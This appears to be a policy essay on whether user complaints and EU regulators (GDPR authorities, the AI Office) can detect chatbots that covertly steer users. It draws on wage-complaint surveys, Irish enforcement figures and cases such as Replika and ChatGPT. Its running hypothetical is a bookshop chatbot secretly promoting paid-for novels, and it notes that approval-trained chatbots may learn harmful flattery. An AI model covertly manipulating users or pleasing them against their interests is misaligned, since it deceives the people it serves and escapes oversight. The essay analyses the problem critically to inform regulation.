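Side effects resemble chatbot manipulation in that their cause is hard to identify. A headache may come from the pill, the illness or a bad night's sleep, just as a buyer can't tell whether she would have chosen the same book anyway. But a doctor has advantages that a chatbot user lacks, because she knows which drug the patient took and sees other patients who take it. That helps to explain why the reports are valuable even though few arrive. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that many warnings about drugs begin with a clinician deciding something might be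 worth reporting. With chatbots, usually only the company can compare many users' conversations.

### Unpaid wages

Most figures from hospitals and medicine describe reports by professionals, so wage law gives a better idea of what affected people do themselves. In *Compliance and the Complaint Gap*, Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 980 hourly workers at 98 large retail and food companies in California. They asked about pay, hours, sick leave and breaks, rather than whether the employer had broken the law, and compared the answers with the legal requirements.

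In the previous year, 91% of the workers had experienced at least one apparent violation. Of these, 22% had complained to anyone, including co-workers. Most of those who complained went to someone at their own company, such as a supervisor, and only 2% of them went to a regulator. Multiplying 22% by 2% gives about 0.4%, so roughly one affected worker in 230 complained to a regulator.

The 0.4% figure is fragile because it represents only about four of the affected workers surveyed. The researchers also recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads, so the sample may not be typical. But other sources point to a similarly low rate. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026), a newer survey of retail and food workers, found that 1.4% of those with violations had reported them to a state or federal agency. NELP (2015), a workers' rights campaign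 group, wrote that 130 overtime violations went unaddressed for every complaint-based investigation by the US Department of Labor.

Ignorance of the law is only one reason people don't complain. Among the Californians who did not complain, 39% thought it would do no good, 20% did not know how, and 13% did not know that their employer was breaking the law. Some feared retaliation, and 53% of those who did complain said that their employer had retaliated, for example by cutting their hours.

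A chatbot company has much less power over its users than an employer has over its workers, so users who notice manipulation may complain more readily. But they may also care less, since an unwanted novel is a smaller loss than unpaid overtime. Asking users in advance whether they would complain would not settle this, because the Californian workers were much more likely to say they would report a serious problem at work than to have reported one when it arose.

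Help from others can make people much more likely to complain. Weil and colleagues found that union members complained to the government about eight times as often as other workers. Chatbot users have no obvious equivalent of a union representative who knows the rules and can compare different people's experiences.

### Complaints from the wrong places

The share of affected people who complain varies, so a regulator can't multiply every company's complaints by the same number to see which company is doing the most harm. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compared worker complaints in different industries with how well those industries complied with wage and safety law. Compliance explained a relatively small part of the variation in complaints. An industry with few complaints may therefore be treating its workers well, or it may employ people who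 can't or won't complain.

A study of San Francisco points to the second possibility. It compared minimum wage complaints with violations estimated from a monthly government survey. According to a summary on the website of the California Domestic Workers Coalition, relying on complaints is inadequate for many of the workers most vulnerable to violations.

People who are worse affected sometimes complain more, though. In the California survey, 19% of workers with one type of violation had complained to someone, compared with 35% of those with all four types. In general practice, serious drug reactions were also more likely than minor ones to be reported. Severity seems to make complaints more likely mainly when the person who could complain can see it. The most successful manipulation may leave its victim more grateful than suspicious.

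Small numbers of complaints also hide inequality. Schneider and colleagues found serious pay violations among 49% of Black workers and 36% of white workers, a difference regulators could not have detected from four complaints.

Uneven complaint rates could mislead a regulator about which chatbots to investigate. A company whose customers are confident, well informed and used to dealing with officials might attract more complaints than a worse company whose customers are lonely or very young. The regulator would then spend its limited time on the wrong company, and more complaints of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

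### What might 10 million affected users produce?

If a chatbot steers 10 million people, the expected number of complaints is 10 million multiplied by the share who notice and by the share of those who complain to an authority.

The bookshop experiment suggests that between about 5% and 13% of people notice when a chatbot is persuading them. The low figure is for hidden persuasion, and the high figure is for persuasion the chatbot had no instructions to hide. Both exclude people who would have suspected a neutral chatbot too. The share could also be zero, as it apparently was on the Reddit forum.

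The wage surveys put the share who then complain at 0.4% and 1.4%. There is no usable rate for housing, and the hospital and drug figures mostly describe professionals. Because a chatbot user may have lost far less than an unpaid worker, the table also includes a rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000. No study supports that rate, and it is included only to show what happens if hardly anyone complains.

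| Share who notice | 0.001% of them complain | 0.4% complain | 1.4% complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 13% | 13 | 5,200 | 18,200 |

The same harm to the same number of people could therefore produce no complaints, a handful or many thousands. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The chatbot actually steers all 10 million, although the one in the political experiment never reached many of its users.
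- People notice as often in daily life as they did in the experiment, though the true rate is probably lower.
- People who notice manipulation complain as often as workers with a wage violation. Some of those workers had not realised that the law was on their side, which makes the rate slightly too low for people who know they have a grievance.
- Nobody complains because of a news story or a campaign.
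- Each person complains once, to an authority that can connect her complaint with the others. Spread evenly over the EU's 27 countries, 2,000 complaints would be about 74 in each.

A survey of chatbot users couldn't count covert steering the way Schneider and colleagues counted wage violations, because users can't describe an instruction they never saw. The workers knew how long they had worked and what they had earned, even when they hadn't recognised a violation as illegal. Patients' injuries leave traces in their medical records, and paired testers can compare how they were treated. The gap between harm and complaints may therefore be wider for AI than in any of these fields.

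Thousands of complaints would not necessarily identify the right company either. About 10% of customers perceived bias even when the bookshop's chatbot described the books neutrally. If 0.4% of those who perceive bias complain, a neutral chatbot with 10 million users would attract about 4,000 complaints. A chatbot that secretly steered the same number of people would attract about 6,000. If the neutral chatbot's users were twice as likely to complain, it would receive about 8,000 and look worse than the chatbot that steered people.

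## What do GDPR complaints bring to light?

People have been complaining to data protection authorities under the GDPR since 2018, so there is a long record of what they report. Ireland's record is especially useful because Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have European bases there. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It counts any contact that needs more than a first reply as a case, including requests for advice. Only 3,385 cases went on to complaint handling, which requires that the case concern the person's own data and a possible infringement of their rights, and that Ireland be the right country to examine it.

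### What people complain about

Access requests accounted for 42% of complaints, erasure requests for 17% and fair processing for 16%. In an access request, a person asks an organisation what data it holds about her and how it uses that data. In an erasure request, she asks it to delete her data. The organisation normally has a month to reply. If it refuses or ignores her, she knows what happened and when, and she can attach her request to the complaint.

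When the authority reviewed its access complaints, it found that most had grown out of a problem that wasn't mainly about data, such as a worsening relationship with an employer, an argument about money or poor customer service. For example, an employee contesting her dismissal might ask for her file in the hope of finding evidence. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, she has named her injury and blamed somebody for it before she uses data protection law.

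In principle, the right of access could expose hidden practices, because it is meant to let people find out what organisations do with their data and check that it is lawful. A chatbot user could ask for her stored conversations and any profile the company has built from them. But something would have to prompt her to ask. The company might also leave the instruction to promote certain novels out of its reply, because the instruction applies to every customer and arguably isn't data about her.

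A complaint about covert steering would probably fall under fair processing. In one fairness case, an employee of the Irish Prison Service accepted the use of cameras in a high-risk workplace but objected to the employer using them to monitor attendance. The authority reprimanded the Prison Service because it could not show that the monitoring was necessary or proportionate. The employee could easily find out about the monitoring because the employer used the footage in a disciplinary process, but a shop that steers customers through a chatbot never has to show them how it did so.

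One persistent person's complaint can still alert a regulator to a problem that may affect many others, as long as that person has noticed it. In 2021, someone who wasn't a Vodafone customer told the company that it had added their email address to another person's account. Vodafone took two years to act, and a company that processed data for it left five access requests unanswered. The authority concluded that the failure was systemic.

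Electronic marketing led to another 245 complaints, 73% of them about unsolicited emails. An unwanted email arrives on its own and usually looks like advertising, whereas the bookshop chatbot's sales pitch looked like help with choosing a book.

### Problems that surfaced without a complaint

In September 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ alleged that an unnamed company was selling precise location data from phones in Ireland. After the broadcast, the Data Protection Commission identified the company and persuaded it to suspend its processing of Irish users' location data. As with covert steering, the people affected had little chance of noticing the practice themselves and so had no reason to complain. The regulator acted because journalists had investigated.

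The authority can also take up a serious problem with an organisation when someone who isn't directly affected reports it, although such a report doesn't count as a complaint. In 2025, whistleblowers' reports about a children's hospital service, together with a notified data breach, led to an unannounced inspection and then an inquiry.

Organisations themselves supply much of what the Irish data protection authority learns. The GDPR requires them to report data breaches that put people at risk, normally within 72 hours. The authority received 6,521 valid breach notifications in 2025, half of them about correspondence sent to the wrong recipient. The GDPR doesn't require organisations to report that a chatbot has steered its users, because steering someone doesn't leak any data.

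The authority fined four organisations in 2025. Two of the fines, against a Dublin education body and the University of Limerick, followed breaches that the organisations had reported. A third, against the Department of Social Protection over its use of facial images, followed an earlier investigation by the authority. The fourth, €530 million against TikTok for transferring European users' data to China, made up nearly all of the year's total. The authority's six other final decisions ended in a reprimand or a finding of no infringement, and most of them concerned how a company had handled an individual's request. In 2025, complaints mostly helped individuals obtain their rights, and at least three of the four fines did not start with a complaint, though one year is too short to establish a pattern.

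### Why so few cases end in a fine

noyb, a campaign group that also brings complaints and lawsuits, analysed official statistics for 2018 to 2023 and found that an average of 1.3% of cases ended in a fine. In noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), the national rates range from 6.84% in Slovakia and 4.19% in Bulgaria to 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands. Ireland's rate was 0.26%. The figures combine complaints with own-initiative cases, so they don't give a complainant's chance of seeing the company fined.

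noyb blames a lack of political will. In its experience, authorities drag out most cases for years before closing them with a settlement or rejecting them. It also doubts that money is the main obstacle, because the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines.

Part of the gap between countries may come from how they count cases. Ireland fined four organisations in 2025, which is 0.02% of its new cases but 0.12% of the cases that went on to complaint handling. The choice of denominator changes the rate almost fivefold. In 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, was still working on a common way to count cases.

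A low rate of fines also doesn't mean that the cases without fines achieved nothing. Many are minor, and a person who wanted a copy of her file may be satisfied once she gets it. A single fine can change how a company treats millions of people, but it still counts as one fine.

The Irish authority says it can resolve many complaints by explaining the law or reminding an organisation of its obligations. It considers this often the best outcome when the problem poses no risk to the person or comes from a misunderstanding. For minor infringements, it may advise the organisation on how to improve. It formally rejected or dismissed only 53 cases in 2025, and says it does so to save its resources for cases with greater risks.

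Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totaling €47,000, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The authority blames its procedures, which require companies facing a penalty to submit physical originals and duplicates of their documents for it to scan and send back. It has asked parliament to change the law.

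noyb is right that fines matter. In its survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that even fines against other organisations would have an influence. But a company that steers its users covertly may expect no one to report it. A higher chance of a fine once a case is open won't deter that company much if it thinks a case is unlikely to be opened at all.

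noyb also compares the 378 fines that Spain's data protection authority issued in 2022, when it received 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in most of Spain that year. It wants to show that data protection authorities are unusually reluctant to punish. The comparison also brings out a difference in detection. Traffic police measure drivers' speed with cameras and radar, and don't wait for another road user to complain. If they did, they would probably issue far fewer tickets, however willing they were to punish.

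### Complaints written with AI

The Irish authority believes that many people now use AI to write their complaints. At the launch of its annual report, the commissioners said some people paste a chatbot's entire answer into the complaint form, along with their own prompt and the chatbot's follow-up responses. The commissioners expected more than 20,000 cases in 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026).

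One of the commissioners, Dale Sunderland, accepted that AI "can help someone" but said his staff now have to work out what the person is complaining about. He advised people to send something short. In its annual report, the authority warned that AI-written complaints are often inaccurate or invalid, which can make it harder for people to exercise their rights.

Complaints rose more sharply at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Pisonero Hernández (2026), in *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, writes that the regulator received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, and linked the rise to AI tools. Most were inadmissible because they fell outside its remit. Admissible complaints rose by only 23%, to 133.

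These figures imply about 108 admissible complaints in 2024, or 19% of that year's total, compared with 5% in 2025. Total complaints rose by roughly 2,170, but admissible complaints rose by only about 25. AI tools may be sending people with complaints about private companies to the Supervisor, which doesn't handle such complaints.

The Irish figures are less discouraging. New cases rose by 45%, and the number that went on to complaint handling rose by 27%, or roughly 720. Their share of all cases fell only from about 24% to 21%. Nobody knows how many of the extra complaints people would have made without AI, but some probably came from people who would otherwise have given up.

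AI could help people who know that something is wrong but not what to do about it, like some of the workers in the Californian wage survey. A chatbot could explain the law and how to complain. It could also help somebody put a vague suspicion about another chatbot into words.

In the seven-step chain, AI therefore mainly raises the probability that a person recognises a wrong, blames the company and complains. It does little to help her notice the influence. It may also lower the probability of an investigation, because each case gets less attention. If AI doubled the share of people who complain but halved the share of complaints that an authority investigates, the chance of a sanction would stay the same.

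Ireland's data protection authority is already short of staff time. About a quarter of its 295 employees deal directly with complaints, so each would have had to handle nearly 220 new cases in 2025, about one every working day. That year, 3,385 new complaints entered complaint handling and the authority concluded 2,569, about two-thirds of which had arrived before 2025.

This matters especially for covert steering, because a single complaint may mean little until it is compared with others. The twelve complainants in the earlier example would each describe a different conversation, perhaps in several pages of AI-written legal argument. Among 20,000 other cases, each complaint could easily look like an ordinary dispute with a shop, and a caseworker might never connect the twelve.

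### What started the chatbot cases?

European authorities have already acted on several chatbots and other AI tools. The cases below are not a complete list, but they show how differently such cases can begin:

| Case | What prompted it | Main issues | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | Press reports of tests on the app | Legal basis, privacy policy, age checks | €5 million fine in 2025, under appeal |
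| ChatGPT, Italy | Press reports of a data breach | Reporting of the breach, legal basis for training, transparency, age checks | €15 million fine in 2024, annulled in 2026 |
| Character.AI, Italy | Own initiative | Privacy information, late risk assessment, protection of minors | €158,000 fine in 2026 |
| Grok training, Ireland | Own initiative | Use of public posts on X to train AI models | Inquiry opened in April 2025 and ongoing at the end of that year |
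| App for creating chatbots, Belgium | Complaint | Training on sensitive conversations without explicit consent | Order to comply in November 2026, still open to appeal |
| Deepfake tools, Italy | Reports from the public | Realistic fakes of people's voices and images | Warning to users of Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff |

The first four cases were formally own-initiative inquiries, although journalists supplied the information that started two of them. Only the Belgian case began with a formal complaint. None of the six concerned manipulation that users had failed to notice.

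That is partly because the GDPR regulates the use of personal data and does not ban manipulation itself. An authority that suspects a chatbot of manipulating people will look for a missing legal basis or a misleading privacy policy, since it can establish those violations. If a decision doesn't mention manipulation, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody complained about it.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered an emergency block on Replika in February 2023 after reading press reports of tests on the app. Replika, made by the US company Luka, creates a virtual companion that can act as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the tests had shown that the app gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The authority confirmed that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address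 and their gender, and that it did not block people who said they were underage.

Users had complained about Replika's sexual content, but in app store reviews, which the authority noted in its order. The authority also observed that the app's features mostly affect a person's mood, which could increase the risks to vulnerable people. That comes close to a concern about manipulation, but the final decision did not include it as a violation. Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), the press release announcing the fine, lists failures concerning the legal basis, the privacy policy and age checks. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the underlying model.

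According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka said during the first inquiry that it improved its model using snippets of conversations together with users' reactions, such as "love" or "offensive", and their satisfaction ratings. A chatbot that learns from approval could learn to please people in ways that are bad for them. The ratings by Claude users that Sharma and colleagues analysed point to the same risk.

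One condition for lifting the block was a plan to let users mark replies as inappropriate. That would help when a sexual message upsets someone, but it would do little about a comforting message that keeps a lonely person from seeing her friends, because she may well mark it with "love".

The ChatGPT case shows how a visible fault can lead a regulator to less visible ones. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) confirms that the authority opened its inquiry on its own initiative after press reports about the bug. The authority then examined OpenAI's legal basis for training its models, what the company told users and its lack of age checks. Users could not have learned from a conversation whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for the training.

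On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because responsibility for the case had passed to Ireland. OpenAI had acquired an Irish establishment, which the Irish authority recognised in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Other inquiries began without any known outside prompt. *AI*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, describes the inquiry into Character.AI, where users chat with fictional characters, as one the regulator opened on its own initiative. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* dates the inquiry's opening to November 2024 and the fine to July 2026. The Irish inquiry into X concerns the use of Europeans' public posts to develop X's Grok AI models, rather than anything Grok told its users.

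Complaints and reports from the public did lead to action in the other two cases. In Italy, several reports about deepfakes led the authority to open an inquiry and issue a warning, according to Garante Privacy (2026). A person who sees a fake video of herself knows she never recorded it, so this harm is much easier to recognise than covert steering.

The Belgian case is better evidence for complaints, because it concerned something users can't see while they chat. The complainants alleged that an app for creating personalised chatbots had trained its AI on users' data without a valid legal basis. The Belgian authority partly agreed (Autorité de protection des données, *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*). It accepted that the company could train on ordinary conversations, which it thought users could reasonably expect. But it found that the company needed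 explicit consent to train on sensitive information, such as a user's health or sexual orientation, and did not have it. The authority gave the company four months to comply, after which it faces penalties of up to €2,000 a day.

People can learn about this kind of training from a privacy policy or the news and then complain, even if they never see any effect of it. Covert steering is different because a company that wants to hide it is unlikely to describe it in a privacy policy.

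Authorities have also acted against manipulative design outside chatbots, and Beltrán lists several cases in *Neutralising Deceptive Patterns*. Spain's authority, where she works, sanctioned a website that used pre-ticked boxes and had no single button for refusing data processing by 130 companies. Italy's authority fined a marketing company €300,000 for making its consent button prominent and the option to continue without accepting hard to see. Ireland's €345 million fine against TikTok partly concerned settings that made children's profiles public by default.

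In cases like these, an investigator can open the website or app and see much the same design as everyone else, but a chatbot's advice changes from one conversation to the next. An investigator who asked the bookshop's chatbot for a novel would receive a friendly, plausible recommendation, and could not tell from that conversation alone whether payment had influenced it. In October 2026, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, warned of the data protection risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots. An authority would need to compare many conversations or see the chatbot's instructions to find out whether such advertising also distorts the advice.

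## What happens when the company is in another country?

Suppose the reader who bought the promoted novel lives in Vienna, and the company that runs the shop has its main EU office in Dublin. She can complain under the GDPR to the Austrian data protection authority, but the Irish one will normally lead the case because the company's main EU establishment is in Ireland. This procedure, called the one-stop-shop, lets people complain in their own country and spares companies from dealing separately with up to 30 national authorities.

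Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been the lead authority for 1,927 cross-border complaints since 2018, and 67% of them reached it through an authority in another country.

### The route of a complaint

A complaint that goes all the way passes through seven steps:

1. The person complains to the authority in her own country.
2. That authority identifies the lead authority under Article 56 of the GDPR and passes the complaint on.
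3. The lead authority investigates and shares what it finds with the other authorities concerned.
4. Under Article 60, it sends them a draft decision. They have four weeks to object, and must give reasons.
5. If nobody objects, the lead authority adopts the decision. If somebody does, it can revise the draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).
6. The Board settles the dispute under Article 65, normally within one month, or two if the matter is complex. Its decision binds the lead authority.
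7. The lead authority adopts a final decision within a month and sends it to the company. The authority in the complainant's country tells her the result.

The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for the investigation or for writing the draft.

### Four and a half years for one complaint

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a Facebook user. Facebook had asked users to accept new terms of service or stop using the site. The terms described personalised advertising as part of the service. According to Bird & Bird's *Meta*, a law firm's summary of the case, the complainant argued that Facebook was forcing people to consent to the use of their data for advertising. Facebook replied that it was not relying on consent, because it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users.

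| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| noyb complains in Austria | 25 May 2018 | |
| Austria passes the complaint to Ireland | 30 May 2018 | 5 days |
| Ireland sends other authorities a draft decision | October 2021 | About 3 years and 4 months |
| The Board settles the dispute over the draft | 5 December 2022 | About 14 months |
| Ireland adopts its final decision | 31 December 2022 | 26 days |

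The transfer date comes from the Irish decision (Data Protection Commission, 2023), and the last two dates come from the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023). Nearly three-quarters of the time passed before the other authorities had a draft to object to.

The dispute added more than a year, but it also changed the result. In its draft, Ireland had accepted Facebook's argument about the contract and found only that the company had not been open enough with its users. According to the lawyers Hill and Hunt (2023), ten authorities objected, including those of France, Germany and Italy (noyb, *Meta Advertising Ban*, 2023). The Board told Ireland to reject the contract argument. Ireland then fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, in a parallel complaint. The other authorities had also asked for higher fines, according to the Law Society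 of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches*.

Meta had three months to bring its advertising into line with the law. In October 2023, almost ten months after the final decision, the Board issued an urgent decision telling the Irish authority to impose final measures on Meta. These measures concerned Meta's use of personal data for behavioural advertising, which is based on what people do online. The Irish authority attached the urgent decision to an enforcement notice against Meta (Data Protection Commission (2023)).

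Meta's court challenge to the EDPB's decision on Facebook was still ongoing almost eight years after the complaint, according to *Clarity in action*, the EDPB's annual report for 2025. The complainant also went to court, because the EDPB had refused access to the case file on the ground that its decision did not harm the complainant's interests. The EU's General Court ruled in July 2025 that the right to see the file does not depend on such harm, and the European Commission has appealed.

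Few cases take this long or go this far. But a complaint that a popular chatbot was covertly steering its users could easily become a similar dispute, because it would concern a large company, a profitable practice and an unsettled point of law. If it also took four and a half years, the company would probably have replaced the model by the time it ended.

### What do the 2025 figures show?

The EDPB's report counts 414 new cross-border cases in 2025, 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and 572 final decisions. There were more decisions than new cases, so many of the decisions must have concerned cases from earlier years. Dividing decisions by new cases therefore does not give a success rate.

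Dividing 572 by 1,299 gives a more believable 44%, but this isn't a success rate either. The annual report appears to count each final decision as a procedure. If so, a single case could add several procedures to the total. According to the accompanying press release (EDPB (2026)), however, 572 of the procedures led to final decisions. On either reading, a final decision may go against the complainant. In February 2025, for example, Ireland's final decision on a complaint about Microsoft found no infringement and dismissed the complaint.

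The Irish figures need similar care. As lead authority, Ireland received 315 valid cross-border complaints in 2025 and concluded 208, some of which had arrived in earlier years. For 163 of those 208, it notified the other authorities of an amicable resolution, in which the company and the complainant settle the matter. It rejected or dismissed 34 cross-border cases. It also had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of the year. These are formal investigations, and a single one can concern millions of people, so counting them together with individual complaints would be misleading.

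Ireland's record since 2018 is a better measure. By the end of 2025, it had concluded 1,519 of the 1,927 complaints it had led, or 79%. The remaining 408 would take about two years to clear at the 2025 rate, even if no more arrived. This percentage doesn't show how long people waited or how many got what they wanted.

It matters that so many complaints end in a settlement. If someone only wants a company to delete her data, a settlement may give her everything she asked for. But if the reader in Vienna settled for a refund on her novel, the shop could keep steering its other customers unless the authority pursued the case.

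noyb published a much bleaker figure in May 2023, on the GDPR's fifth anniversary. In noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023), 85.9% of its more than 800 cases were still undecided. People sometimes take this to mean that the cases had been waiting for five years, but noyb had filed them at different times. More than 58% had been waiting for over 18 months. Authorities had made a legal determination in only 3.9% of the cases, while the parties had settled or withdrawn roughly 6%.

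These numbers are consistent with the Irish ones. noyb's cases went to authorities in many countries, and noyb often brings contested cases that test the law, which are harder to settle than a complaint about a late reply to an access request. The Irish figure is also more than two years newer and counts settlements as concluded cases.

The authorities say they now work together better. The Board made no binding decisions in 2025, and its annual report presents this as progress in building consensus. That is reasonable evidence that fewer disputes went unresolved, but it doesn't show that investigations got faster, and the Facebook complaint lost most of its time during the investigation. A better sign is that Ireland concluded 43% more cross-border complaints than in 2024. But it still received about 100 more than it concluded, so the backlog grew.

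### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU's new regulation on GDPR procedure is meant to speed up cross-border cases. It will apply to complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, so it will not help people who are already waiting. The law firm Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* sets out the main time limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Declare an incomplete complaint inadmissible | 2 weeks from receipt |
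| Pass an admissible complaint to the lead authority | 6 weeks from receipt |
| Send the other authorities a draft decision | 15 months after the lead authority confirms that it is responsible |
| Extension for exceptionally complex cases | Up to 12 more months |
| Complete the simple cooperation procedure | 12 months |

Simple cooperation is a shorter procedure for cases that raise no difficult questions. A case about covert steering would probably not qualify. The recitals of the European Union's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) generally exclude cases that affect large numbers of people in several countries, raise a general legal question or overlap with other fields of law. A covert steering case could therefore take 27 months to reach a draft if the lead authority used the full extension. Ireland took about 40 months in the Facebook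 case, so the new limit would have saved at least a year.

A late decision remains valid, which weakens the deadlines, but missing one can have consequences. When the lead authority extends its time limit, another authority can warn it that people's rights need urgent protection. If the lead authority then misses the extended deadline, the law presumes that the need is urgent, which allows the other authority to take temporary measures in its own country for up to three months.

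Complainants also gain stronger rights. Before the lead authority circulates its draft, they will learn its reasons for any preliminary findings and have three to six weeks to comment. They can ask to see the file if the decision could adversely affect their interests. The company has similar rights, and the authority must normally tell it about the complaint without delay. The authority may postpone telling the company to protect the investigation. This could matter a great deal with a chatbot, because a company that knew an investigation was coming could change the system prompt before anyone looked at it.

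The regulation also introduces early resolution for complaints about individual rights, such as access and erasure. An authority can close a complaint once it has evidence that the alleged infringement has ended, unless the complainant objects within four weeks. This should help people who are still waiting for a copy of their data. The recitals limit early resolution to cases where the complainant can properly assess the proposed outcome, and a customer who doesn't know how the chatbot steered her could hardly do that.

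Early resolution could also hide a pattern. The authority in the complainant's country may close a case before passing it to the lead authority. If people in ten countries asked a company for their chatbot data and complained about the reply, each country's authority could close its case as a minor dispute. The regulation still lets the lead authority act on repeated or systemic infringements, but the lead authority would first have to recognise that the cases were connected.

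### One office for some AI systems

The AI Act treats companies that operate across Europe differently. Since 27 July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI has made the AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the Act against certain systems. National authorities do not share these cases or vote on the result.

The amended Article 75, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to PPC Land, the designated platforms and search engines include Amazon's store,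 Google Search and Instagram.

The AI Office's exclusive powers cover the provider, which develops the system or has it developed. They cover a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, only if it belongs to the same corporate group. Who enforces the Act against a chatbot therefore depends on who made it and who uses it:

| Chatbot | Who enforces the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| A general chatbot from the company that built its model | The AI Office |
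| A shopping assistant built into a designated platform by the platform's owner | The AI Office |
| A bookshop's own chatbot, built on another company's model | A national authority |
| A chatbot made by a model company and used by an independent bookshop | The AI Office for the model company, a national authority for the bookshop |

In the last case, if the chatbot favours certain novels, the cause might be the shop's system prompt or the way the model company trained its model. A customer can't tell which, so she can't know where to send her complaint. The AI Office may refer a complaint to a national authority, but its complaints tool requires the complainant's consent for this, according to PPC Land.

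National authorities also keep responsibility for some systems that would otherwise go to the AI Office. These include AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The GDPR also continues to apply, so a complaint that a chatbot company has misused personal data still goes through the one-stop-shop, even if the AI Office is investigating the same chatbot for manipulation.

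The AI Office has strong powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU and order the company to give access to its AI system, explain the system, and keep relevant data. If the company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The company may also offer commitments to put things right, which the AI Office can make binding.

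A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act. The office must reply within four months on whether it will act, but that deadline doesn't cover the action itself. The law requires the office to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, so its speed will partly depend on how much money it gets.

Central enforcement removes the step in which authorities negotiate over a draft. That step took 14 months in the Facebook case, but it also let other authorities overturn Ireland's acceptance of the company's main argument. The AI Office must consult the authorities involved where appropriate and notify the national authority before restricting a system in its country, but they can't outvote it. If the office is too lenient, they will have no equivalent of the ten objections in the Facebook case.

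### Would a faster procedure have helped the reader?

Unlike the reader in Vienna, the Facebook complainant could describe the alleged infringement on the first day, because Facebook had shown its users the new terms. The procedure was slow, but it was clear what it should examine. The reader remembers a pleasant conversation about novels, so she has no reason to complain, whatever deadlines apply in Dublin or Brussels.

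In the seven-step chain, the new deadlines and the AI Office's powers mainly make an investigation and a sanction more likely after a complaint arrives. If every admissible complaint led to both, the earlier invented figure of 1.6 sanctions per 10,000 affected people would rise to about 6, but the same share of people would notice the harm.

A few quick decisions might also persuade more people to complain. Chatbot users who suspect manipulation may think, as many of the Californian workers did, that complaining will do no good, especially if the procedure takes years.

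Central enforcement could make better use of the complaints that arrive. The 2,000 complaints in the earlier estimate averaged only about 74 per country. If all 2,000 went to the AI Office, its staff would have a much better chance of noticing that they concerned the same chatbot. Under the GDPR, the lead authority should eventually receive most of them too, apart from those that other authorities had already settled.

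The AI Office can act without a complaint. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement before it opens a formal investigation, but before then it can use many of its powers on its own initiative, including requesting information and carrying out inspections. An official could ask a company how its chatbot chooses which products to recommend, even if every customer was satisfied, though the office would first have to decide which of many chatbots to ask about.

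## Can others complain for people who noticed nothing?

A complaint would help the AI Office choose which chatbot to investigate, and the person complaining doesn't have to be a victim. This is the best argument for relying on complaints. If a campaign group, an employee, a journalist or one alert customer finds out that a shop's chatbot is pushing certain novels, a single report can start an investigation that protects every customer, including those who noticed nothing.

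Suppose n people are in a position to find out about a harm, and each has a probability q of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With twenty people and a 5% chance for each, that is 64%, even though each person is very unlikely to report. With only three people it is 14%. Assuming independence can overstate the chance of a report, because twenty colleagues who fear the same employer may all keep quiet for the same reason. The calculation also leaves out how people come to be in a position to find out.

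### Campaign groups

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for her, as noyb did for the Facebook user in Austria. EU countries may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. A German consumer association did this against Facebook over an app centre where using an app meant agreeing that its maker would receive the user's data. The EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR allows such cases. It was enough that the processing could affect identifiable people. The association did not have to name an affected person or prove that Facebook had infringed a particular person's rights.

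The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions creates a similar route in consumer law. Organisations approved by an EU country can seek an order to stop an illegal practice without a consumer's authorisation or proof that anyone lost money. The directive now also covers infringements of the AI Act, so an approved consumer group could sue a company over a manipulative chatbot even if no customer had contacted the group.

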